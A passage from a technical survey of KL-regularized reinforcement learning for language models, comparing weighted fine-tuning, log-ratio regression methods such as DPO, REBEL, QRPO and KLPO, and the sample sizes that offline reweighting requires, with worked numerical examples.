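The change moves the optimum. On the first four attempts, a response ends the dialogue only if it is correct, so the training examples for those attempts contain only correct responses. Correct responses to the same dialogue history have the same return, so they have the same weight. A policy that fits these examples exactly will answer correctly on the first attempt, with the correct answers in the same proportions as under the reference model. This policy is the filtered model, which p* approaches only as β goes to zero. Changing β or γ would not affect the filtered model. Both settings still matter in practice because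 a real model shares its parameters among prompts and attempts, and the weights determine which prompts and attempts it fits best.

Training on the last response lowers the penalized score only slightly on easy prompts, but on hard ones it can move the policy much further from the reference model than the KL penalty justifies. Suppose the model has two attempts, and the reference model succeeds on the first 40% of the time and, after a wrong answer, on the second 30% of the time. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.1 and no repetition penalty, p* still begins with a wrong answer in 14% of dialogues, because success on the second attempt is rewarded nearly as much as success on the first. A policy that always succeeds on the first attempt has a penalized score of 0.91, compared with the maximum of 0.92. On a harder prompt, where the reference model's first attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, that policy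 scores 0.54, compared with a maximum of 0.79.

### Prompts on which every trajectory fails

When every trajectory for a prompt fails, the estimated weights still average one, so the model imitates the failures. With 16 trajectories per prompt, this happens on 5.8% of prompts, which carry about the same share of the total training weight.

If the reference model can never solve the problem, equal weights are correct, because the target is then the reference model. But if each trajectory has a 1% chance of an immediate success, a failure's true weight is about 0.005. Sixteen failures aren't enough to tell which case holds. GRPO doesn't imitate these failures, because it gets no reward signal from a group of equal rewards.

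The repetition penalty makes the weights in such groups unequal. A trajectory with five different wrong answers gets 55 times the weight of one that repeats a single answer, so the model learns to keep changing its answer on problems it cannot solve. That may be useful when it has further attempts, but the difference in weight does not reflect correctness.

Using more trajectories per prompt reduces the problem. The share of prompts on which every trajectory fails drops from 11.5% with four trajectories to 2.0% with 128. Performance generally improved as the number of trajectories grew, and with few trajectories it approached that of equal-weight training. This doesn't isolate the harm from imitating failures, because the share of prompts with only successes also fell, from 53% to 13%, and those prompts too provide little contrast between good and bad trajectories.

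### Random feedback and luck

DRIFT's feedback is deterministic, so the same answer always leads to the same message. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that assuming determinism is adequate for reasoning without interaction but fails for agents whose users and tools can reply in different ways. A trajectory can then get a high weight because of lucky replies as well as good decisions.

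Consider an agent with two actions. The safe action always returns 0.6. The risky one returns 1 or 0 with equal chance, and so 0.5 on average. The reference model picks each action half the time, and β = 0.1. Multiplying each trajectory's probability by exp(R/β) gives

safe: 0.5 · e⁶ ≈ 202

risky, lucky: 0.25 · e¹⁰ ≈ 5,507

risky, unlucky: 0.25 · e⁰ = 0.25

The risky action has 96% of the total weight, nearly all of it from lucky trajectories. Weighted fine-tuning therefore trains the policy to take the risky action 96% of the time. The policy still wins only half the time when it takes that action, because training doesn't change the odds.

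The true optimum of the penalized objective depends on the average returns, 0.6 and 0.5. It multiplies the odds of the safe action by exp((0.6 − 0.5)/0.1) = e, which gives the safe action a probability of 73%.

| Policy | Probability of the risky action | Expected return | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fitted to trajectory weights | 96% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
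| True optimum | 27% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Weighted fine-tuning leaves the agent worse off than no training at all, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The formula for p* reweights everything in a trajectory, including the environment's part. Under p*, the risky action wins more than 99.99% of the time. No policy can achieve this, so the two directions of the KL divergence have different optima. The identity J_β(θ) = β log Z(x) − β KL(p_θ‖p*) still holds for policies acting in the real environment, so online training, which minimizes the reverse KL, still leads to the 73% policy. Weighted fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL and leads to the 96% policy, an error that online training avoids.

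Levine describes the same risk-seeking behaviour in control as inference. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, exact inference computes the value of an action with random consequences as

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E[ exp(V(s′)/β) ]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that the environment produces. This gives the risky action a value of 0.93, as if the agent could influence the outcome. Both works correct the error with variational inference, which restricts the search to distributions that keep the environment's true probabilities.

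Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives the corresponding soft values. The formula for V* stays the same, and without discounting Q* becomes

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ V*(s′) ]

The average over the environment's replies is now an ordinary one, and only the average over the agent's actions is exponential. In the example, the values of the safe and risky actions are 0.6 and 0.5, and V* is 0.562. The weight exp((Q* − V*)/β) is therefore 1.46 for every safe trajectory and 0.54 for every risky one, whether it was lucky or not. Training with these weights recovers the 73% policy.

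A stored trajectory doesn't contain enough information for the repair, because it shows only one outcome of each action. Estimating an average requires several continuations from the same point, or a network that predicts values from many similar situations. As Liu shows, random replies also invalidate the argument for the earlier limit on how much the optimum can raise a trajectory's probability, because good and bad luck keep the soft values from cancelling along the trajectory.

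Luck distorts the weights less when β is larger. When returns vary little compared with β, the exponential average exceeds the ordinary average by about the variance of the returns divided by 2β. In the example, the excess falls from 0.43 at β = 0.1 to 0.12 at β = 1, where the weighted policy takes the risky action just over half the time. However, a larger β also reduces what the policy can learn from real differences between actions.

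### Weights linear in the reward

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, also train on stored conversations, but they use the reward itself as the weight:

L(θ) = −E[ R(τ) · Σ_t log p_θ(a_t|s_t) ], with τ drawn from the model that produced the data

Here a_t is the agent's response at turn t and s_t is the conversation before it. The loss comes from the same lower bound on expected return that Qin and Springenberg used. Unlike DRIFT, the method trains on every turn and credits each with the full reward.

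Its optimum is proportional to p_ref(τ|x) · R(τ) if the reference model produced the data. It has no temperature, and its preference for better trajectories is mild. A reward of 0.9 gets 1.3 times the weight of a reward of 0.7, compared with 7.4 times under exponential weights at β = 0.1. Adding a constant to all the rewards changes this optimum but not p*. If every reward lies between 9 and 10, the weights are almost equal and training barely distinguishes good conversations from bad ones.

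Linear weights have one advantage that Mukherjee and colleagues don't discuss. The average of a linear weight over random outcomes is the average reward, so luck cancels out. In the example with the safe and risky actions, linear weights make the safe action more likely than the risky one, though its probability is 55% rather than the optimal 73%.

A second version, SWiFt, subtracts the task's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 become 1, 0 and −1. This removes the dependence on the scale of the rewards. However, below-average conversations get negative weights even if they are good, and the loss is no longer a lower bound on expected return.

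The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six sets of questions, with and without instructing the model to write out its reasoning. The user in these conversations follows a script, posing the problem, encouraging the model to think more deeply, and then asking for a final answer. GPT-4o scored each conversation, and the score served as the reward. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the 12 comparisons. With written reasoning, it was 3 to 15 points more accurate on all six sets than supervised training that used only the highest-scoring conversations. Without written reasoning, the differences were smaller, and supervised training led by 2 points on the science questions in ARC. The standard errors are mostly between 2 and 4 points.

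Accuracy rose more than the reward did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SWiFt raised accuracy with written reasoning from 28% to 70%, but the overall score GPT-4o gave fell from 5.87 to 5.59 out of 10. MMLU questions have four options, so 28% is close to chance. Some of the improvement may come from learning to state the final answer in the expected form.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare their methods with online training. They argue that PPO and GRPO need rewards for individual tokens, but GRPO can work with one score per response. Their results support using graded rewards instead of a cutoff, but don't show how much worse the offline approach performs than online training.

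### Sampling from the target without training

Agentic Monte Carlo, the method of Hwang and colleagues described earlier, approximates samples from the target by copying and dropping parallel trajectories instead of training the model. In the main experiments, it runs 15 trajectories and resamples them at one or two fixed steps. If the reward comes only at the end, the chance of copying a partial trajectory is proportional to exp(V*(s)/β), where s is its current state. When all trajectories finish, the method keeps the one with the highest reward.

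Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's replies as part of the reference distribution, so their target also favours trajectories with lucky replies. This need not be a mistake for their method, because it chooses among outcomes that have already happened. In the example above, it could take the risky action in several copies of the environment and keep one where the action won. But this requires an environment that can be copied and discarded, such as a simulator. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases can't undo its unlucky attempts.

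Much of Agentic Monte Carlo's improvement over a single trajectory comes from having 15 attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online store, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.11 with one trajectory, 0.40 with the best of 15 independent ones, and 0.49 with Agentic Monte Carlo. Resampling made a larger difference for Llama-3.2-11B on the crafting tasks in TextCraft, where the scores were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.54. Agentic Monte Carlo beat the best of 15 in nine of ten comparisons on the three main benchmarks. The exception was GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, which scored 0.89 with the best of 15 and 0.79 with Agentic Monte Carlo, probably because the value network discarded trajectories that would have succeeded.

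Agentic Monte Carlo costs less up front than training the model, but more each time it is used. With Qwen-2.5-3B on simulated science experiments, GRPO cost about $395 to train and $5 to evaluate with one trajectory per task, and it scored 0.18. Agentic Monte Carlo cost $148 to prepare. It scored 0.13 with five trajectories per task and 0.22 with 20, but evaluation with 20 cost $211. At those prices, the savings on training disappear by the second pass through the test tasks. The case for the method is stronger for models that only their developer can train. With GPT-5.1 generating five trajectories per task, it scored 0.52, though much of the gap over GRPO reflects the stronger model.

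## Fitting the target by regression on log-probability ratios

Weighted fine-tuning uses the formula for p* to weight a supervised loss. Taking the logarithm of the same formula gives an equation for each trajectory:

β log( p*(τ|x)/p_ref(τ|x) ) = R(τ) − β log Z(x)

The logarithm on the left is the log-ratio, which measures how much more probable a trajectory is under the target than under the reference model. The right side is the return minus an intercept, β log Z(x), which is the same for all trajectories of the same prompt. In the four-trajectory example at β = 0.5, the intercept is 0.38, so β times the log-ratio should be −0.38 for τ₁, 0.12 for τ₂, and 0.62 for τ₃ and τ₄.

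Least squares can fit a policy to these equations. Put p_θ in place of p*, and let the residual be the amount by which the equation fails:

d(τ) = β log( p_θ(τ|x)/p_ref(τ|x) ) − R(τ) + β log Z(x)

L(θ) = E[ d(τ)² ]/(2β), with τ drawn from the data distribution μ

The residual equals β log(p_θ/p*), so the loss is zero only if the policy agrees with p* on every trajectory that μ can produce. If μ can produce every trajectory that the reference model can, p* is the only policy with zero loss.

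The exact solution therefore doesn't depend on how often each trajectory appears in the data. Unlike weighted fine-tuning, regression doesn't need the factor p_ref/μ to correct for this. It needs only p_ref(τ|x), which the reference model can compute for any text. When the data contained the example's four trajectories in equal numbers, weighted fine-tuning without the correction gave τ₄ a probability of 40%, while an exact regression fit gives it 3%, the same as p*.

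### How the gradient compares

The gradient of the regression loss is the average of d(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ|x) over the data. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* compares this gradient with the online gradient, which it rewrites as an average over the reference model's samples. The table lists the factor that multiplies ∇log p_θ in each of these two updates and in weighted fine-tuning, up to a constant scale.

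| Method | Factor for a sample from the reference model | Quantity that training minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | −d · p_θ/p_ref | KL(p_θ‖p*) |
| Weighted fine-tuning | exp(R/β)/Z | KL(p*‖p_θ) |
| Regression | −d | Average of log²(p_θ/p*) over the data |

The regression gradient is the online gradient without the importance weight p_θ/p_ref. Regression uses only the logarithm of that weight, which varies far less. At the start of training the weight is 1, so both methods take the same first step on average.

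Unlike weighted fine-tuning, regression directly lowers the probability of poor trajectories. It stops when they reach their target probabilities, whereas a fixed negative weight on failures would keep lowering those probabilities. For example, τ₁'s residual is zero once its probability has fallen from 0.60 to its target of 0.28, and if the probability falls further, the update raises it again.

All three methods have p* as their optimum if some θ reproduces it. Otherwise their optima can differ, and the regression's optimum depends on the data. Regression penalizes a stored trajectory equally for being ten times too probable or ten times too improbable, but it doesn't directly penalize errors on text that is missing from the data.

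Running an online algorithm on stored data does not have the same effect as regression. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a problem small enough to compute every probability. When trained on the reference model's samples, the paper's regression method converged to p*, but a policy gradient with a KL penalty did not. The results differ because regression in effect penalizes half the squared log-ratio (Schulman's k2 estimator), whose gradient matches that of the KL divergence only on samples from the current policy.

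### What a wrong intercept does

A baseline doesn't change the average gradient in online training, but in regression, an error ε in the intercept adds ε · E[∇log p_θ(τ|x)] to the gradient. This expectation is zero only when the samples come from the current policy, so a wrong intercept changes the optimum on stored data.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, work out the new optimum for data from the reference model. Let ρ(τ) be a trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With an intercept c, the optimum satisfies

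log ρ(τ) + k · ρ(τ) = (R(τ) − c)/β

where k is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If c equals β log Z, then k is zero and the solution is p*. If c is too low, k is positive, and the extra term holds back the trajectories whose probability would otherwise grow most. If c is too high, k is negative and the policy moves further than p* does, which makes a loss of variety more likely.

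As in weighted fine-tuning, a few samples give a poor estimate of Z(x) on hard prompts. If the reference model passes a prompt 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the true intercept, β log Z(x), is 0.54, but an estimate from eight samples is 0 if they all fail and at least 0.79 if any passes. Unbounded rewards make estimation even harder. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1.

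### Differences between two responses

Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt removes Z(x):

R(y₁) − R(y₂) = β log( p*(y₁|x)/p_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( p*(y₂|x)/p_ref(y₂|x) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this equation to train on preferences without a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO replaces the reward difference with the right side of the equation, and p* with p_θ, so the predicted probability depends only on the policy and the reference model. It then adjusts θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

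REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses least squares to fit the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference in their numerical rewards divided by β. If the rewards are 1 and 0.5 and β = 0.5, the log-ratios should differ by 1. DPO uses only which response was preferred. With one label per pair, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so the pair sets no finite target for that gap.

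Both losses depend only on the gap, so the two responses can become less probable together without increasing the loss. This could not happen if the data covered every possible response, because the probabilities must sum to one. With only a few stored responses per prompt, the lost probability can go to text outside the data. Matrenok and colleagues give this drift as a main reason to fit absolute rewards instead. They also point out that when both responses are better than the policy's current outputs, training on their difference may still make one of them less probable.

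### Averages over a group

When the policy p_θ equals the target p*, the penalized return R(τ) − β log(p_θ/p_ref) equals the intercept β log Z(x), so its average over a group of responses can estimate the intercept during training. Tang and colleagues use this average in AGRO, which minimizes the variance of the penalized return among responses to the same prompt. They prove that p* is the only policy with zero variance if the data have the same support as the reference model. With two responses per prompt, the loss is the same as REBEL's up to scale. On samples from the current policy, the gradient of the loss has the same direction as the gradient used in online training, so one algorithm can use both online and offline data.

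The AI company Moonshot used a simpler average, the mean reward, to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. Its method is a form of policy mirror descent, which repeatedly solves the KL-regularized problem with the latest policy as the reference. In a blog post, Xu, Lu and colleagues note that most discussions had treated Moonshot's method as an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty and a moving reference.

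The mean reward is close to β log Z only when β is large, and it is lower than β log Z unless all the rewards are equal. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), Xu and colleagues prove that when the mean reward replaces β log Z, each exact step solves the KL-regularized problem with an extra penalty. This penalty is proportional to the average of (ρ(τ) − 1)² under the reference model, so it mainly restrains large increases in probability.

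The effect is greatest on hard prompts. With pass/fail rewards and β = 0.1, p* raises a pass rate of 10% to 99.96%, but the mean-reward version raises it only to about 75%. From a pass rate of 50%, both exceed 99%. Because Kimi's method updates the reference and repeats, the main drawback of a smaller step is slower training. Using the mean reward also makes the fit less sensitive to a lucky or unlucky group of samples. On the 1% prompt above, one pass among eight samples raises the estimated mean reward from 0 to 0.125, but the estimate of β log Z from 0 to 0.79. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Xu and colleagues found that the mean-reward version was more stable than fitting the estimated log Z(x) and performed better than GRPO.

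### A learned or precomputed intercept

Another way to fit the intercept is to minimize the squared residual over both θ and a separate estimate of log Z(x). Trust-PCL, which Nachum and colleagues introduced for control problems, does this with a soft value function. Relative trajectory balance (Venkatraman and colleagues, 2024) came from research on generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two losses differ only by a factor of β². The proof sets the soft value at the start equal to β log Z, after which the two residuals match term by term.

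The equivalence contradicts a claim by Venkatraman and colleagues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty samples inaccurately from the target. Their evidence included a toy problem in which this method missed some of the 25 clusters of points. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to a reward function that had changed the target. With a corrected reward and off-policy data, the basic REINFORCE algorithm recovered the intended distribution as accurately as relative trajectory balance.

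FlowRL applies this kind of loss to language models and learns Z(x) while the policy trains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, object that errors in the learned Z(x) distort the policy's updates, and that the shared loss doesn't measure those errors separately. Since Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, they estimate it before training starts. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* had already done this with samples from the reference model, but those samples are rarely correct on hard prompts.

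DISA instead draws eight solutions per prompt from the much larger Qwen3-235B. It averages exp(R/β) · p_ref/p_T over them, where p_T is the larger model's distribution, and the ratio corrects for the change of model. A small network then learns to predict the logarithm of this average from the prompt. The network stays fixed while the policy trains online on fresh responses. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. (GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses probability ratios for whole responses.)

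| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| GSPO | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| FlowRL | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| DISA | 33.5 | 65.5 |

FlowRL is the closest comparison because it differs from DISA mainly in how it gets Z(x). DISA leads it by less than a point on both models, but the results on individual benchmarks are mixed. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DISA scored higher than FlowRL on AIME 2025 (59.2 to 53.3) and lower on OlympiadBench (56.8 to 60.1). On coding problems, where a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, the same model scored 31.4 with DISA and 30.9 with FlowRL.

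A small difference is to be expected, because the policy trains on its own samples, where an error in the intercept averages out of the gradient and adds only noise. Wang and colleagues prove that p* remains a stationary point of on-policy training even if the frozen estimate is biased. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the estimate's accuracy, which may be poor, because p_ref/p_T is a product over every token of a long solution and DISA averages this ratio over only eight solutions. The larger model's solutions were still more useful for estimating Z(x) than as examples to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning on them, using a small set of added parameters, scored up to 13.8 points lower than DISA.

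### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating Z(x) by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is then an integral with a known value:

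Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and the intercept is 0.77. Under the target, a response at the 77th percentile therefore keeps its reference probability, the best possible response becomes ten times as probable, and the median response becomes about a fifteenth as probable. The target places 63% of its probability on the top tenth of the reference model's responses. QRPO still has to estimate each quantile from a sample of the reference model's rewards, but this is much easier than estimating an average of exponentials.

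The resulting policy is the exact optimum for the quantile reward, not for the original one. Quantiles keep the order of the responses and discard the size of the differences, although Matrenok and colleagues show that further transformations can restore a chosen shape while keeping Z computable. Pass/fail rewards fit the method badly. If the reference model passes a prompt 1% of the time, a pass has a quantile of 1 and a failure has a quantile of 0.99. At β = 0.1, this small gap raises the odds of passing by only about 11%. (Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate value of Z for rewards with few possible values, but that doesn't widen the gap.)

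One experiment with QRPO used LeetCode programming problems, with the share of test cases passed as the reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of tests on average before training. QRPO raised this average to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO, a method similar to DPO that normalizes for length, to 22.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the average to 18.8%. The reported uncertainties are 1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, so QRPO clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning but led DPO only modestly.

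The team also compared the four methods on general chat, training each in more than 200 settings across two models and two data sets. QRPO consistently had the best reward-model and AlpacaEval scores. QRPO and REBEL, which use the rewards directly, showed less bias towards long answers than DPO and SimPO, which use the rewards only to pick the better response.

### The data's own model as the reference

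An agent's attempt at a task may last minutes and finish at an unpredictable time. To avoid waiting, developers let machines keep generating trajectories with an older copy of the model while training continues. The generation software can also assign slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with the same parameters. The KLPO method in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* deals with both mismatches by using the sampler, the model that generated the trajectory, as the reference in its log-ratio.

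Using each trajectory's own sampler as the reference suits stale data because the log-ratio directly measures the mismatch between the policy and the sampler, with no importance weight to clip. The generating software records the sampler's log-probabilities during generation, so training needs no separate reference model in memory. But different samplers have different targets, so a policy trained on a mixture of their trajectories fits a compromise between those targets. The reference also changes as the samplers improve during training, as it does when training in rounds.

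KLPO treats the intercept as a free number and chooses the value that minimizes the average squared residual. For a given prompt and policy, that value is

c(x) = E[ R(τ) ] + β KL(p_samp‖p_θ), with τ drawn from the sampler p_samp

When the policy reaches its target, c(x) equals β log Z(x). In the four-trajectory example at β = 0.5, with the reference model as the sampler, the mean return is 0.25 and the KL term at the target is 0.13, so c(x) is their sum, 0.38. Kimi's mean-reward approximation omits the KL term.

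Estimating c(x) for whole responses requires several responses to each prompt. With only one, the fitted intercept cancels the entire residual and the model learns nothing. KLPO's main version therefore works on single tokens. It replaces the return with the token's advantage, which is the sampler's average return after choosing that token minus its average return before the choice. Advantages average zero, so the intercept reduces to β times the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

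The advantages are unknown, but *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that the final return can replace them without changing the average gradient. This requires subtracting the mean of ∇log p_θ under the sampler's next-token distribution from each token's ∇log p_θ. A few extra tokens drawn from that distribution give an estimate of the mean. Training then needs only one trajectory per prompt and no value model.

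The KLPO paper reports no experiments and leaves large-scale evaluation to future work. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026). Its method, OAPL, also uses the sampler as the reference, but it fits whole responses and estimates β log Z(x) from a group of responses. On three sets of mathematics competition problems, OAPL reached higher peak accuracy than GRPO with importance weights. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, after generating about a third as many responses. The sampler was sometimes 400 updates old. *KARL* (2026) uses the same loss to train large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, and reports stable training without importance weights.

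OAPL's success is weaker evidence for p* as a target than it seems. Sakhi and colleagues point out that, in practice, OAPL uses a larger β to estimate the intercept than to scale the log-ratio. The larger β brings the intercept closer to the mean reward, which makes the target more conservative than p*. They get the same effect directly by setting the intercept to the mean reward minus β. Their version was less sensitive than OAPL to the choice of β and more stable when the sampler was old.

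### Why token-level and response-level targets differ

Fitting KLPO perfectly at every token does not generally produce p*, even when the sampler is the original reference model. At each point s in the text, the token-level target multiplies the sampler's probability of a token by exp(advantage/β) and divides by a constant Z_s. Over a whole response with deterministic feedback, the advantages add up to the return minus the sampler's average return for the prompt. The product of the constants Z_s depends on which points the response passes through, whereas p* divides every response's weight by the same Z(x). The two targets therefore agree only if that product is the same for all responses to the prompt.

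The advantage measures how good a token is if the sampler writes the rest of the response, while the soft value behind p* also reflects improvement in later choices. In the earlier example of tokens A and B, the token-level target therefore nearly eliminates A, which p* keeps. Another round would hardly restore A, because by then the sampler nearly always finishes well after either token, so A has little advantage over B.

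Average returns are better suited to random environments. In the example with safe and risky actions, the token-level target is the true optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that random tool outputs add noise but no bias to the token-level gradient.

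## How much offline data reweighting needs

Weighted fine-tuning approximates the target distribution with a finite set of weighted, stored trajectories. When a few trajectories have most of the weight, the effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of trajectories in the data set.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much inequality in the weights costs:

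ESS = (Σ_k w_k)² / Σ_k w_k²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n, the number of samples, when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single trajectory has all the weight. For a large sample from the reference model, ESS/n approaches 1/E[w(τ)²].

In the four-trajectory example, this fraction is 56% at β = 0.5 and 10% at β = 0.1. Sixteen samples are worth about nine equally weighted ones at β = 0.5 and fewer than two at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the fraction approaches the probability that the reference model achieves the highest return. For a pass/fail reward, this is the reference model's pass rate.

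Reweighting also can't restore a trajectory that isn't in the data. The reference model produces τ₄ 1% of the time, so the probability that 16 samples all miss it is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. The target for β = 0.1 gives τ₄ a probability of 10%. The trained model may still produce τ₄ if the data lacks it, because training starts from the reference model, but the loss doesn't favour it.

### The exponential rule

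Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate takes roughly exp(KL(p*‖p_ref)) samples. This KL divergence is the average of log w(τ) over the target, so a typical trajectory from the target has a weight of about exp(KL). Such trajectories make up most of the target but only about exp(−KL) of the reference model's output, so finding one takes about exp(KL) samples from the reference model.

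The rule is approximate. If log w(τ) typically varies by s around its average, the required number of samples may differ from exp(KL) by a factor of about exp(s) in either direction. With far fewer samples, the average weight is usually well below its true value of 1, so the estimate of Z(x) is too low.

The rule gives about 7 samples per prompt at 2 nats and 485 million at 20 nats. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed on some tasks correspond to about 22,000 samples. The 16 trajectories per prompt that Mu and colleagues used for DRIFT correspond to 2.8 nats.

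A difference of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. If returns lie between 0 and 1, KL(p*‖p_ref) cannot exceed 1/β, so a target 20 nats away requires a β of 0.05 or less. With a pass/fail reward and a pass rate of ρ, the divergence also cannot exceed −log ρ, so the rule never gives more than 1/ρ samples. Rewards without an upper limit can require far more. If they follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, the divergence is 50 nats and the rule gives about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculated 10⁴⁰ for this case, and neither number is attainable.

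The effective sample size can suggest a much larger requirement than the exponential rule, because a few enormous weights can dominate the average squared weight, E[w(τ)²]. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds this average and can be far smaller. In the four-trajectory example at β = 0.1, they are close: exp(KL) is 8.9 and the average squared weight is 9.6. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example where the reference is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. There, exp(KL) is about 3,700, but the average squared weight is 2.8 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) offers an alternative effective sample size based on KL, n / exp(KL(ŵ‖u)), where ŵ is the normalized weights and u is equal weights. For large samples in the four-trajectory example, this is 74% of n at β = 0.5 and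 11% at β = 0.1.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the relative error in estimating a rare event's probability vanishes if and only if the sample size n becomes large compared with the weight of a random draw from the target. For a pass/fail reward and a very small β, that weight is 1/ρ, so an accurate estimate requires many passing trajectories.

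### Samples that look adequate

A developer rarely knows KL(p*‖p_ref) in advance, and the effective sample size computed from stored samples can be misleadingly high. In the four-trajectory example, 16 samples contain neither τ₃ nor τ₄ 19% of the time. If such a set has 11 copies of τ₁ and five of τ₂, its effective sample size at β = 0.1 is 5.1, about three times the 1.7 that the large-sample formula gives, even though it is missing τ₃ and τ₄, which together make up 98% of the target. If all 16 samples for a pass/fail prompt fail, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 16, the highest possible.

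Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for the estimated variance, a common check on whether a sample is large enough. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. The check can therefore pass long before the estimate is accurate.

They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples. When the sample size n is too small, one weight usually makes up most of the total. But they give a case where this check fails. The reference has N equally likely outcomes, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until that outcome is drawn, all the weights are equal. A hard prompt with one rare correct answer has the same structure, so the check would not reveal that the answer is missing from the sample.

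### Estimating the partition function

Mu and colleagues bound the error in their estimate of Z(x) with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the exponentiated returns. To estimate Z(x) to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

K ≥ ( exp(R_max/β) − exp(R_min/β) )² · log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trajectories per prompt. For a fixed ε, this number grows like exp(2R_max/β) as β falls.

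With returns between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and 16 trajectories, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error in estimating Z(x) is below about 7,500. Z(x) is about 11,000 for a prompt that the reference model passes half the time and 221 for one that it passes 1% of the time, so the guarantee is weak for the easier prompt and useless for the harder one. The bound is loose because it ignores how rarely the large values occur. According to the bound, estimating Z(x) to within 10% on the harder prompt takes 1.8 million trajectories, but a calculation from the actual variance gives about 38,000.

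DRIFT worked with 16 trajectories partly because its task was fairly easy for the reference model. About 74% of the stored trajectories end in a correct answer. If every prompt had that pass rate, a pass/fail target would be at most 0.3 nats from the reference. But pass rates differ between prompts, and small groups often contain only successes or only failures, which leaves little basis for weighting one trajectory over another.

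### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the data's distribution μ represents the target. A common measure is the largest importance weight,

C = max_τ p*(τ|x)/μ(τ|x)

so a small C means good coverage. If C is 10, every trajectory is at least a tenth as probable in the data as under the target. If the target can produce a trajectory that μ never does, C is infinite.

When feedback is deterministic, returns lie between 0 and R_max, and the data come from the reference model, C ≤ exp(R_max/β). This follows from the earlier limit on how much the target can raise a trajectory's probability. Liu credits the bound to Foster and colleagues (2025). In the four-trajectory example, the bound is 7.4 at β = 0.5, where C is actually 3.4, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, where C is 9.8. For pass/fail rewards, C also cannot exceed 1/ρ, so coverage is poor only if β is small and successes are rare.

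R_max is the maximum total reward for a trajectory. If each of H steps can earn a reward of up to 1, R_max is H and the bound becomes exp(H/β), which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### How the loss falls with more data

Theoretical work on offline learning usually measures a policy by how far its penalized score falls below the maximum. By the identity for J_β, this shortfall equals β · KL(p_θ‖p*). Much of this work studies contextual bandits, in which a learner chooses one action in each context and receives a noisy reward. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The learner knows the reference policy but must estimate the rewards from data.

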